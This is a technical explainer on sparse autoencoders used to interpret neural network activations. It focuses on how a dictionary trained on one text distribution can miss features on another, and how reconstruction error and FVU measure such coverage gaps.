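# Detecting what a sparse dictionary misses on a new kind of input

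## How a sparse dictionary is trained and why it can miss things

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers use to describe the inner state of a neural network. They approximate each state by adding together a few of these directions. Some directions match things a person can name (French text, a bug in a program, a particular city), so the dictionary shows roughly what the network is representing. To train the dictionary, researchers run the network on a large collection of text, record its states, and fit the directions to them. People then use the dictionary on other kinds of input. If the network represents something there that has no direction in the list, the description leaves it out. The omission is hard to detect because nobody has a complete list of what the network represents to check against.

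### Activations and features

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each token. Vision models do the same for small patches of an image. The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers instead look for meaningful directions in the space of possible activations.

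A *feature*, in the sense used from here on, is a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". The working assumption is that each feature $j$ has its own direction $w_j$, and that the activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of these directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j v_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $v_j(x)$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present, and for most features on most tokens it is zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) warn that the idea that features correspond to directions "isn't a trivial claim". They support it with the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They also argue that because most of the computation in a layer is linear, the next layer can pick out a property in one step if it lies along a direction.

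A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues use the word *superposition* for a network that uses these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because a feature that is present makes those with nearby directions look slightly present too. If features are rare enough, they seldom occur together and the interference is small.

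Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the network stores $h = v_1 - v_2$. A simple decoder reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both look absent. With $p = 0.01$, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. A decoder for such a representation therefore needs a nonlinear step, which is one reason a sparse autoencoder has one.

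Elhage and colleagues also watched superposition arise while training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four in opposing pairs, and at 90% it kept all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of toy model with equally important features, and under some conditions some of them still get no direction. If the network itself has dropped a property, its absence from a dictionary of activations should not count as an omission by the dictionary.

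Researchers dispute whether features really are directions. Shi and colleagues review the evidence, including a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, each lying in a plane. Swapping the contents of those planes changed the models' answers on two simple tasks, so the models do use the circles. But a circle can also appear when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so the interpretation remains contested. Other work found a curved representation of how many characters a line of text contains. A dictionary can only approximate a curve with several directions, one for each stretch of the curve, so it makes little sense to ask which single direction is missing. Most of the methods for finding omissions still assume that features are directions.

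### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a sparse dictionary is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation and tries to output the same activation after squeezing it through a sparse code. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder. In slightly different notation:

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

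$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, which gives one score (the *pre-activation*) for each of $M$ dictionary entries. $M$ is normally much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives a list of strengths, $z(x)$. The decoder multiplies each strength $z_i$ by its direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A dictionary entry, with its direction and strength, is called a *latent* rather than a feature, because whether it matches a feature of the network has to be checked.

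Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small on average over a large set of recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on using many latents, weighted by $\lambda$. The two terms conflict because, for a given method and dictionary size, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction. The standard measure of how many latents are active is *L0*, the number of nonzero entries in $z(x)$, averaged over activations.

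Early SAEs used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and used the sum of the strengths as the penalty. This penalty is easy to optimise, but the SAE can lower it by making every strength a little too small, which makes the reconstruction worse even when the SAE has chosen the right latents. Two later rules avoid this problem.

**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, train it on the reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty, since the rule fixes L0 at $k$.

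**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a latent scores 0.9 when its feature is present and 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. Plain ReLU lets the false 0.3 through. Lowering the constant in the encoder by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the true 0.9 to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and keeps the 0.9. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 directly. A tiny shift in a threshold usually changes nothing on a given activation, so the loss on that activation usually has zero slope with respect to the threshold. They therefore estimate the slope of the *average* loss, using the activations whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

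The choice of rule matters when the inputs change. A JumpReLU dictionary's L0 can differ between its training text and other inputs, while a TopK dictionary still selects $k$ latents for every activation, whether or not $k$ of them fit.

### Why the training data decide what it learns

The loss is an average over the *training distribution*, the inputs whose activations the dictionary learned from. It has no term for the *target distribution*, the new collection of inputs on which someone wants to use the dictionary.

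The gradient of the squared error with respect to a direction $d_i$ is $-2\,z_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x})$, so each training step moves $d_i$ towards the error left over on the activations where latent $i$ was active. If a feature $j$ never occurs in the training distribution, its strength $v_j$ is always zero, and neither the recorded activations nor the left-over errors contain a contribution from it along $w_j$. The feature therefore has no influence on the learned directions, though one of them may still lie near $w_j$ by chance or because features overlap.

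A rare feature still influences training, but it competes with other features for the dictionary's $M$ latents. In an idealised case where features do not overlap and one latent can capture one feature perfectly, giving a latent to a feature of frequency $p$ and strength $v$ removes an error of $v^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ each time the feature occurs. The average gain is $p\,(v^2 - \lambda)$. If two features are equally strong but one is a thousand times rarer, giving the rarer one a latent yields a thousandth of the gain, so it loses out when there are too few latents for both. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic data, where the true features are known, in which dictionaries likewise recover frequent features better than rare ones.

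Adding latents helps only if there is enough data to train them. An inactive latent gets no update from the reconstruction error, since $z_i$ is zero in the expression above, and a latent that stops firing, called a *dead* latent, tends to stay that way. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the left-over error. With this term and a better starting point for the encoder, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million, trained on GPT-4 activations on 40 billion tokens. They also measured how much data a dictionary needs before it stops improving, and for GPT-4 the number of tokens grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$. A dictionary ten times larger would therefore get about 4.5 times as many tokens, so with $k$ fixed each latent would be active on fewer than half as many.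 Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend must break at some point, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would shrink towards zero.

An experiment by Makelov and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that the choice of training data matters. It used a narrow task in which the small language model GPT-2 has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences performed nearly as well as a dictionary the researchers had built by hand from labelled examples, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The general-text SAEs took more resources to train and so were tuned less, which may explain part of the gap. I still expect some of the difference to remain with equal tuning, as the calculation above also suggests.

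### How large a dictionary rare concepts need

Researchers at Anthropic measured the competition in 2024 using Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents, though only about 12 million were alive in the largest. They took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the training data, and checked whether each dictionary had a latent for it. Common names nearly always had a latent, very rare names did not, and larger dictionaries covered rarer names.

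In a dictionary with $N$ live latents, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with on the order of a billion live latents for the same chance. If a concept must also occur some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, that data must grow in proportion.

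This is an extrapolation to about eighty times the size of the largest dictionary tested, and it rests on single-word names because they are easy to count. Even these can be ambiguous, as when "lead" the metal is mixed up with "lead" the verb. The extrapolation also covers only latents dedicated to one concept. A dictionary without a latent for New York City might still identify it by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York State. The main difficulty for anyone applying a dictionary to new inputs is that the experiment could not separate two explanations for a missing latent. Because the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's own, a rare concept might lack a latent either because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training text or because Claude never learned to represent it strongly.

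If coverage depends on the dictionary's own training data, changing that data can greatly reduce the number of latents needed. Suppose a drug is mentioned once in a billion tokens of web text but once in a hundred thousand tokens of clinical notes. By the same rule, a dictionary trained on the notes would need only about 100,000 live latents to have an even chance of covering the drug.

### Using a dictionary on other inputs

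Most people do not train a new dictionary for each purpose, because training a good one takes a lot of computing power. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. So researchers apply a dictionary trained on general text to medical records, chat transcripts or another language, or use it to look for a rare behaviour such as deception. Rare behaviours are perhaps the most troubling case, since researchers are interested in them precisely because they appear so little in ordinary text.

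A sparse dictionary sometimes works on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. The training data for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries included no images and none of the formatted conversations in which people use the model, but some latents still responded to a concept in both pictures and words. However, the largest of those dictionaries had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them.

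An SAE returns a reconstruction for any activation, even when a feature in it has no latent. Part of that feature's contribution stays in the error, $x - \hat{x}$. The rest, where $w_j$ overlaps with directions in the dictionary, can affect the strengths of latents that normally represent something else.

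## What counts as a coverage gap

A *coverage gap* is something the network represents on the target distribution for which the dictionary has no latent of its own. To make this exact, fix a network, a layer and a dictionary, and suppose that feature $j$, with direction $w_j$, occurs on more than a negligible share of the target activations. The dictionary has a gap at $j$ if none of its directions lies close to $w_j$:

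$$\max_i \cos(d_i, w_j) < c$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers choose the cut-off $c$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a synthetic experiment with an alignment threshold of 0.9. In a real network nobody knows $w_j$, so researchers with labelled examples of a concept usually check how well a latent's firing matches the labels instead.

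A dictionary can fail to describe a feature properly for five reasons:

- No latent has the feature's direction.
- Several latents imitate the feature together, so the reconstruction is good although the feature has no latent.
- A latent with the right direction exists, but the encoder does not switch it on.
- The network's representation has a structure that does not fit the dictionary's assumptions, so more training data would not help.
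- The dictionary is too small, and it fails just as badly on its training distribution.

A latent that exists but stays off is not a coverage gap under the definition above, even though the description leaves out a feature in both cases. The distinction matters because new training data can supply a missing direction but won't repair an encoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between structure, sparsity, training data and encoder accuracy. They recommend testing one suspected cause at a time and keeping the other conditions equal.

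### An example in three dimensions

In a small example, activations have three numbers and the dictionary has two latents, with directions $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0)$. The encoder uses the activation's first number as the first latent's score and its second number as the second latent's score. As in a JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires when its score exceeds a threshold, here 0.5.

| Activation | Latents that fire | Reconstruction | Squared error |
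|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| (1.41, 1.41, 0) | both | (1.41, 1.41, 0) | 0 |
| (1.41, 1.41, 0), if only one may fire | one | (1.41, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (1.2, 0, 1.6) | first | (1.2, 0, 0) | 2.56 |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0.16 |

The activation (0, 0, 2) contains a feature along the third axis. No latent has a component along that axis, so the SAE reconstructs none of the feature, and the squared error is the activation's full squared length, 4.

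Now suppose (1.41, 1.41, 0) contains a single new feature of strength 2, whose direction lies halfway between $e_1$ and $e_2$. Its cosine with either latent is only 0.71, so it has no latent of its own, but the two latents together reconstruct it perfectly. Someone reading the latents would conclude that two familiar features were present. If only one latent may fire, as in a TopK SAE with $k=1$, the squared error is 2, half of the squared length. Whether a gap shows up in the error therefore depends partly on how many latents may fire.

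However, two familiar features of strength 1.41 would produce exactly the same activation. Whether a new feature exists depends on how the network uses the diagonal direction, which we can't determine from this one activation.

A new feature can also overlap with one latent and not the other. For example, the activation (1.2, 0, 1.6) contains a new feature of strength 2 in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first latent fires at 1.2 even though its own feature is absent, which leaves an error of (0, 0, 1.6). A new latent fitted only to this error would point about 37 degrees away from the new feature's direction.

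With (0.4, 0, 0) there is no gap, because the first latent has the right direction and the feature is only too weak to pass the threshold. Leaving the latent off may even give a lower training loss. If each active latent adds a penalty of 0.25, switching this one on would remove an error of 0.16 but add 0.25 to the loss. The two balance at a strength of 0.5, which is the threshold, since $0.5^2 = 0.25$. A feature that is strong in the training text but usually weak in the target text would be missing from the description for this reason.

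### Imitation by several latents

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested how well existing latents can substitute for a missing one. They trained SAEs on an image model's (DINOv3's) activations for photographs of ten kinds of object, then trained SAEs again without any pictures of one kind, the tench, a fish. To see whether an SAE could still pick out tench, they looked for the latent, or the set of latents firing together, that best matched the tench label. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of selected inputs that are tench) with recall (the fraction of tench inputs that are selected) and equals 1 for a perfect match.

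When the training data for TopK SAEs included tench, a single latent reached an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of latents reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. That lower score reflects a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so when the latents learned without tench fired together, the input was nearly always a tench, but they missed about four in ten tench inputs. Scores for the other nine classes hardly changed.

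This is good evidence that a dictionary can partly describe a class it wasn't trained on. But the test was favourable, because tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate in DINOv3's activations, and Zhang and colleagues used the labels to find the right combination of latents. Someone who didn't know tench was missing would have had no reason to look for that combination, and would have seen only familiar latents firing together.

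### Latents that stay off

Besides dropping weak features, an encoder can leave a latent off when switching it on would lower the training loss. *Sparse coding* describes an activation by keeping the directions fixed and searching for the strengths that minimise the loss on that activation. An SAE replaces the search with a single formula for every activation. The formula is much faster but gives worse strengths, and researchers call this shortfall the *amortisation gap*.

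*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinear function must have such a gap, even in settings where sparse coding can recover the true strengths. The gap arises because there are more latents than dimensions. A linear map of an activation with $n$ numbers cannot produce more than $n$ independent scores, so the strengths of some latents affect the scores of others. No choice of thresholds corrects this for every activation.

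Each latent also has an encoder direction that differs from its decoder direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports median angles of 24 to 50 degrees between the two across families of SAEs. At 50 degrees, an activation lying exactly along a latent's decoder direction gets a score about a third lower than it would if the two directions matched, other things being equal. Some of this tilt is probably useful, because it helps keep the latent from firing on other directions by mistake. But it also means that a dictionary can contain the right direction while the latent for it fails to fire.

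One well-studied example is *absorption*, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of each token as the concept. In one TopK dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s near the start" stayed off on 682 tokens beginning with s, and on 306 of these a latent for the fragment "st" fired. In the TopK dictionaries, the general latent usually had a positive score, but other latents outranked it. Absorption depends heavily on sparsity. In TopK dictionaries of 65,000 latents with an L0 of 20 to 40, it affected 22–32% of the tokens whose first letter a simple classifier could read from the activation. In every TopK dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more, it affected at most 2.4%.

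In absorption, the latent that fires in place of the general feature's latent also carries part of that feature's direction, so the reconstruction error may be small. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the network is not representing the feature.

One can test whether the encoder is at fault by keeping the dictionary's directions and replacing the encoder with a search on each activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tries this and finds that the result still performs worse than a method that learns its own directions by search. This suggests that the directions are at fault, although the paper elsewhere calls the encoder the bottleneck. How much each contributes probably varies between dictionaries.

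### Structure that does not fit the assumptions

Some failures remain however much data the dictionary gets. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) traces them to the shape of the region in which a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum exceeds a constant, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This suits a concept that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ most active latents fire, so each latent's region is a set of wedges spreading out from the origin. The wedges suit concepts that differ in direction, and the fixed $k$ suits concepts that all need the same number of latents.

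Concepts in real networks may break these assumptions. Some may depend on how long the activation is as well as on where it points. Concepts may also differ in how many dimensions they need: the circle of weekdays takes two. Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), which works with distances. Each latent has a *prototype* $p_i$, a point in activation space, and the strengths are

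$$z(x) = \text{Sparsemax}(s), \qquad s_i = -\beta\,\lVert x - p_i \rVert_2^2$$

The score $s_i$ rises as the activation gets closer to a prototype, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Sparsemax subtracts one number from all the scores and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the strengths add up to 1. With scores of −0.1, −0.4 and −2, it subtracts −0.75 and gives strengths of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the second score were −1.5, only the first latent would be active, with a strength of 1, so the number of active latents can vary with the input.

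The simplest of the four experiments shows why more data would not help. It used six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. They were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternating between distance 3 and distance 1. The outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it. Any straight line with an inner cluster on one side has at least one outer cluster on that side too. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 on both, while TopK did rather poorly on both. The SAEs had 128 latents for six concepts and the dataset held a million points per concept, so the failure can't be due to too few latents or too little data.

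One test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for the larger clusters and explained over 80% of the variance at nearly all settings.

The remaining experiments used real activations. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, an earlier version of the image model in the tench experiment, SpaDE had the best-matching latents for all ten classes of photographs and matched four of them perfectly.

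In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary of this work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) claim that a latent "will never activate" for a concept outside the bounds its encoder imposes. Their own experiment supports a weaker claim, because ReLU latents did fire on the inner clusters. Those latents also fired on other clusters, so no latent fired only on an inner concept.

SpaDE's advantage also may not carry over to language models in general. The experiments used concepts that exclude one another, because each point belonged to one cluster and each photograph to one class. A language model's activation normally contains many features at once, and strengths that must add up to 1 are a poor fit for a sum of independent features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of SAE on sentences that each had a voice, a tense,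 a sentiment and a subject area, measuring how closely the best single latent tracked each concept. TopK and an SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations did best among the methods that learn without labels, and SpaDE did not stand out. Lubana is an author of both this paper and the SpaDE paper, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the result.

The wider point about assumptions has better support. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts that vary continuously, such as years, temperatures and colours. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, but these still spread each concept over many more latents than it has dimensions. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The reconstruction preserved the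 shape of the concept, but no single latent or small group of latents represented it.

An SAE for images also assumes that neighbouring patches are independent, because it encodes each one separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE that links the codes of adjacent patches. This SAE scores better on every proxy for interpretability in the paper but reconstructs the activations less well, so reconstruction error alone would make it look worse.

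### Dictionaries that are too small

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the feature along the third axis also occurs in the training distribution, on 1% of activations, and the other two features are much more common. The dictionary has only two latents, so training leaves the third feature without one. At strength 2, that feature adds an average of $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ to the squared error. If it is equally common in the target distribution, it adds the same amount there, so the new inputs don't cause this error. A two-latent dictionary trained on the target distribution would do no better.

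But if the feature occurs on 20% of target activations, it adds 0.8. The dictionary looks much worse on the target, even though it is missing the same direction as before. Two latents trained on the target might well cover this feature and drop one of the others. So whether a dictionary is too small depends partly on which features are common in the inputs someone wants to use it on.

A small dictionary can represent more concepts if it combines latents. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 latents can distinguish at most 1,000 concepts if each concept gets one latent, but 500,500 if a concept may also correspond to a pair. Real dictionaries fall far short of this limit because most pairs will not match anything useful. Letting more latents fire does not always help. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features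 at $k=20$ but only 23.4% at $k=50$.

### Unusual inputs and altered networks

An input can be unlike anything in the training distribution without exposing a gap. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ never occurred together in training, the activation (3, 3, 0) is unusual, but the two latents reconstruct it exactly. An input may also look unusual under the dictionary without containing anything the network represents. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial activations along random directions and chose sets of latents to identify known classes while excluding these activations. At one setting, the sets failed to exclude 2.2% of the artificial activations for images and 0.6% for sentences from reviews. Such activations are easy to recognise as foreign, but they probably contain no feature for a dictionary to miss.

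A gap can also occur on an input that looks ordinary. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ often occurred together in training, a new feature along their diagonal produces activations indistinguishable from familiar ones. A weak new feature is also easy to overlook. The squared error between (2, 2, 0.3) and (2, 2, 0), for example, is only 0.09. Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unusual inputs, can therefore miss gaps and also flag inputs that have none.

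A different problem arises when the network itself has changed. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the activations a network computes for the same text. Suppose it turns the direction of the first feature by 30 degrees towards the third axis. At strength 2, the feature now gives the activation (1.73, 0, 1). The first latent still fires, at 1.73, but leaves a squared error of 1 because the feature's direction has changed, although neither the feature nor the text is new.

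The two changes often come together, for example when researchers apply a dictionary trained on a base model and web text to chat transcripts in its chat version. They can separate the effects by running both kinds of text through both versions of the network. Running the original web text through the chat model shows whether fine-tuning alone raises the error, and running the chat transcripts through the base model shows whether the new inputs alone raise it.

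## Reconstruction error on the new distribution

A natural first check for gaps is to run the dictionary on activations from the target distribution and measure the reconstruction error. Gaps tend to raise this error, and measuring it requires no labels and little computing power. But the result depends on the quantity used to normalize the error and the tokens included in the average, and these choices can change which of two kinds of text appears to have the higher error.

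### Squared error, FVU and explained variance

The average squared error over many tokens is hard to interpret alone, because activations in some layers are far longer than in others. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the variance of the activations, which gives the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert_2^2}$$

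Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the denominator as the error from always predicting the mean. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the mean, and a dictionary that does worse than that scores above 1. *Explained variance* is one minus FVU.

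With two distributions there are two means to choose from. Write $\mu_S$ for the mean on the training distribution and $\mu_T$ for the mean on the target distribution. Averaging over target activations,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu_S\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu_T\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mu_T-\mu_S\rVert_2^2$$

so using the training mean makes the denominator larger and the FVU smaller. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the training mean. One could also divide by the training distribution's variance for both kinds of text. A further version, in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), divides the *variance* of the error by the variance of the activations. Taking the variance subtracts the average error first, so an error that is the same on every token counts for nothing.

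Suppose a dictionary has a squared error of 20 on its training text, where the activations have a variance of 100, so its FVU there is 0.20. Its squared error on the target text is also 20, of which 12 comes from a constant error vector. The target activations have a variance of 50 around their own mean, which is a squared distance of 30 from the training mean.

| Version of FVU on the target text | Calculation | Result |
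|---|---|---|
| Target mean | 20 / 50 | 0.40 |
| Training mean | 20 / (50 + 30) | 0.25 |
| Training variance | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
| Variance of the error | (20 − 12) / 50 | 0.16 |

Depending on the version, the dictionary looks twice as bad on the target text as on its training text, or slightly better.

The constant part of the error matters when looking for coverage gaps. A feature such as "this text is in Russian" is present on nearly every token of a Russian collection, so it shifts the mean and adds little to the variance. If the dictionary has no latent for it, nearly the same vector is missing from every reconstruction, and the last version in the table does not count this error. It is safer to use the target mean and report the squared length of the average error (12 here) separately. The choice of denominator matters much less when comparing two dictionaries on the same text, since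 both errors are divided by the same number.

### Matching L0 and token position

If L0 rises on the target text, the extra active latents can improve the reconstruction and hide a gap in the dictionary. To compare dictionaries fairly, researchers train several versions with different sparsity penalties, plot error against L0, and compare the curves at the same L0. Someone with a single pretrained JumpReLU dictionary could instead raise or lower all its thresholds until L0 matches, although this changes the dictionary they meant to test.

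L0 can rise simply because the target activations are longer, which pushes more scores over their thresholds. When Lieberum and colleagues scaled activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B back to their usual length, L0 fell, but the trade-off between L0 and error became very slightly worse.

Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error at each position for dictionaries from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It was close to zero at the start of a text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For dictionaries of the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, it then rose more slowly before levelling off. They suggest that, at least for the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens, the error rises because later tokens have more context.

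Collections of short texts therefore tend to have a lower average error than collections of long ones. If the squared error averages 10 over the first 100 tokens and 20 after that, texts of 100 tokens average 10 and texts of 1,000 tokens average 19. The error would nearly double from chat messages to long reports even if the dictionary covered both equally well. Cutting both collections to the same length, or comparing the error position by position, removes this difference.

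### Scores on four kinds of text

The clearest figures for a dictionary on unfamiliar text are in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), where Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues measured them as a baseline for a method of adding latents. They trained an SAE on layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, using educational web pages, and took a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B from the Llama Scope collection. They ran both on general web text, United Nations debates, chemistry texts and Russian web pages.

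| Text | Qwen SAE: explained variance | L0 | Llama Scope: explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.719 | 50 | 0.672 | 55 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 | 0.668 | 55 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.551 | 52 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 0.657 | 54 |

The Qwen SAE's FVU nearly doubles on Russian, from 0.281 on general text to 0.545, even though it uses seven more latents per token. Its FVU on Russian would probably be even higher at an L0 of 50. On chemistry, the SAE uses three fewer latents per token than on general text, which might explain a little of the drop in reconstruction quality but surely not most of it.

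Llama Scope loses almost as much as the Qwen SAE on chemistry but hardly anything on Russian, so Russian isn't hard for all sparse dictionaries. Llama Scope's training text may have contained more Russian, or the two networks may represent Russian differently. We can't tell which from these scores. The smallest differences are also weak evidence. Koriagin and colleagues give two scores for the same Qwen SAE on UN debates, 0.693 and 0.695, so Llama Scope's fall of 0.004 there could easily be noise.

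Lieberum and colleagues compared more kinds of text, using subsets of the Pile, a large public collection. They measured how much the network's predictions worsened when it ran on the reconstructions, which is only indirect evidence about the reconstruction error. Their dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of proceedings from the European Parliament, and they suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. The dictionaries did best on mathematics problems generated from templates, possibly because the problems are so formulaic. If so, the good score on mathematics reflects how easy the text is more than how many mathematical features the dictionaries cover.

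### Changed inputs and changed networks

A higher error can also come from fine-tuning instead of the new inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* addresses this with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the network's weights. The study compares three configurations:

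- the original CLIP with a general-purpose SAE
- the fine-tuned CLIP with the same SAE
- the fine-tuned CLIP with an SAE trained for the new kind of image.

Including the original CLIP separates the effect of the images from the effect of fine-tuning. The specially trained SAE shows how much of the loss a better-suited dictionary can recover.

The general-purpose SAE became unreliable as the images grew less like those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Reconstruction error, L0 and the accuracy of classifications made from the reconstructions all got worse. Retraining the SAE on the fine-tuned network recovered much of the loss. A fourth configuration, the original CLIP with an SAE trained on that model's activations for the new images, would be needed to tell how much of the recovery came from adapting to the images and how much from adapting to the altered weights.

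Fine-tuning does not always cause this much trouble. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) studies CLIP after a lighter adaptation that adds learned prompts to the input. The latents' strengths changed only slightly, and most of the gain in accuracy came from linking existing concepts to the new classes. An old dictionary probably works better here because the learned prompts don't change CLIP's own weights.

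Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar comparison on responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model reconstructed the responses reasonably well but left more variance unexplained than dictionaries trained on the chat model. Both sets were trained on the same documents, with chat formatting added for the chat model, so neither set's training data included real conversations. The difference in unexplained variance therefore mostly reflects the change in the network and the formatting.

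### Excess error

Error can also be higher on new text when the dictionary has no gap, because some text is harder for every dictionary of a given size and sparsity. Suppose a perfect dictionary has a latent for every feature, but only 50 latents can fire on each token. Suppose also that the features are equally strong and at right angles to one another. If each token of one text contains 60 features, the dictionary leaves out 10 of them, or 17% of the activation's squared length. If each token of another text contains 100, it leaves out 50, or half the squared length, which is three times the error.

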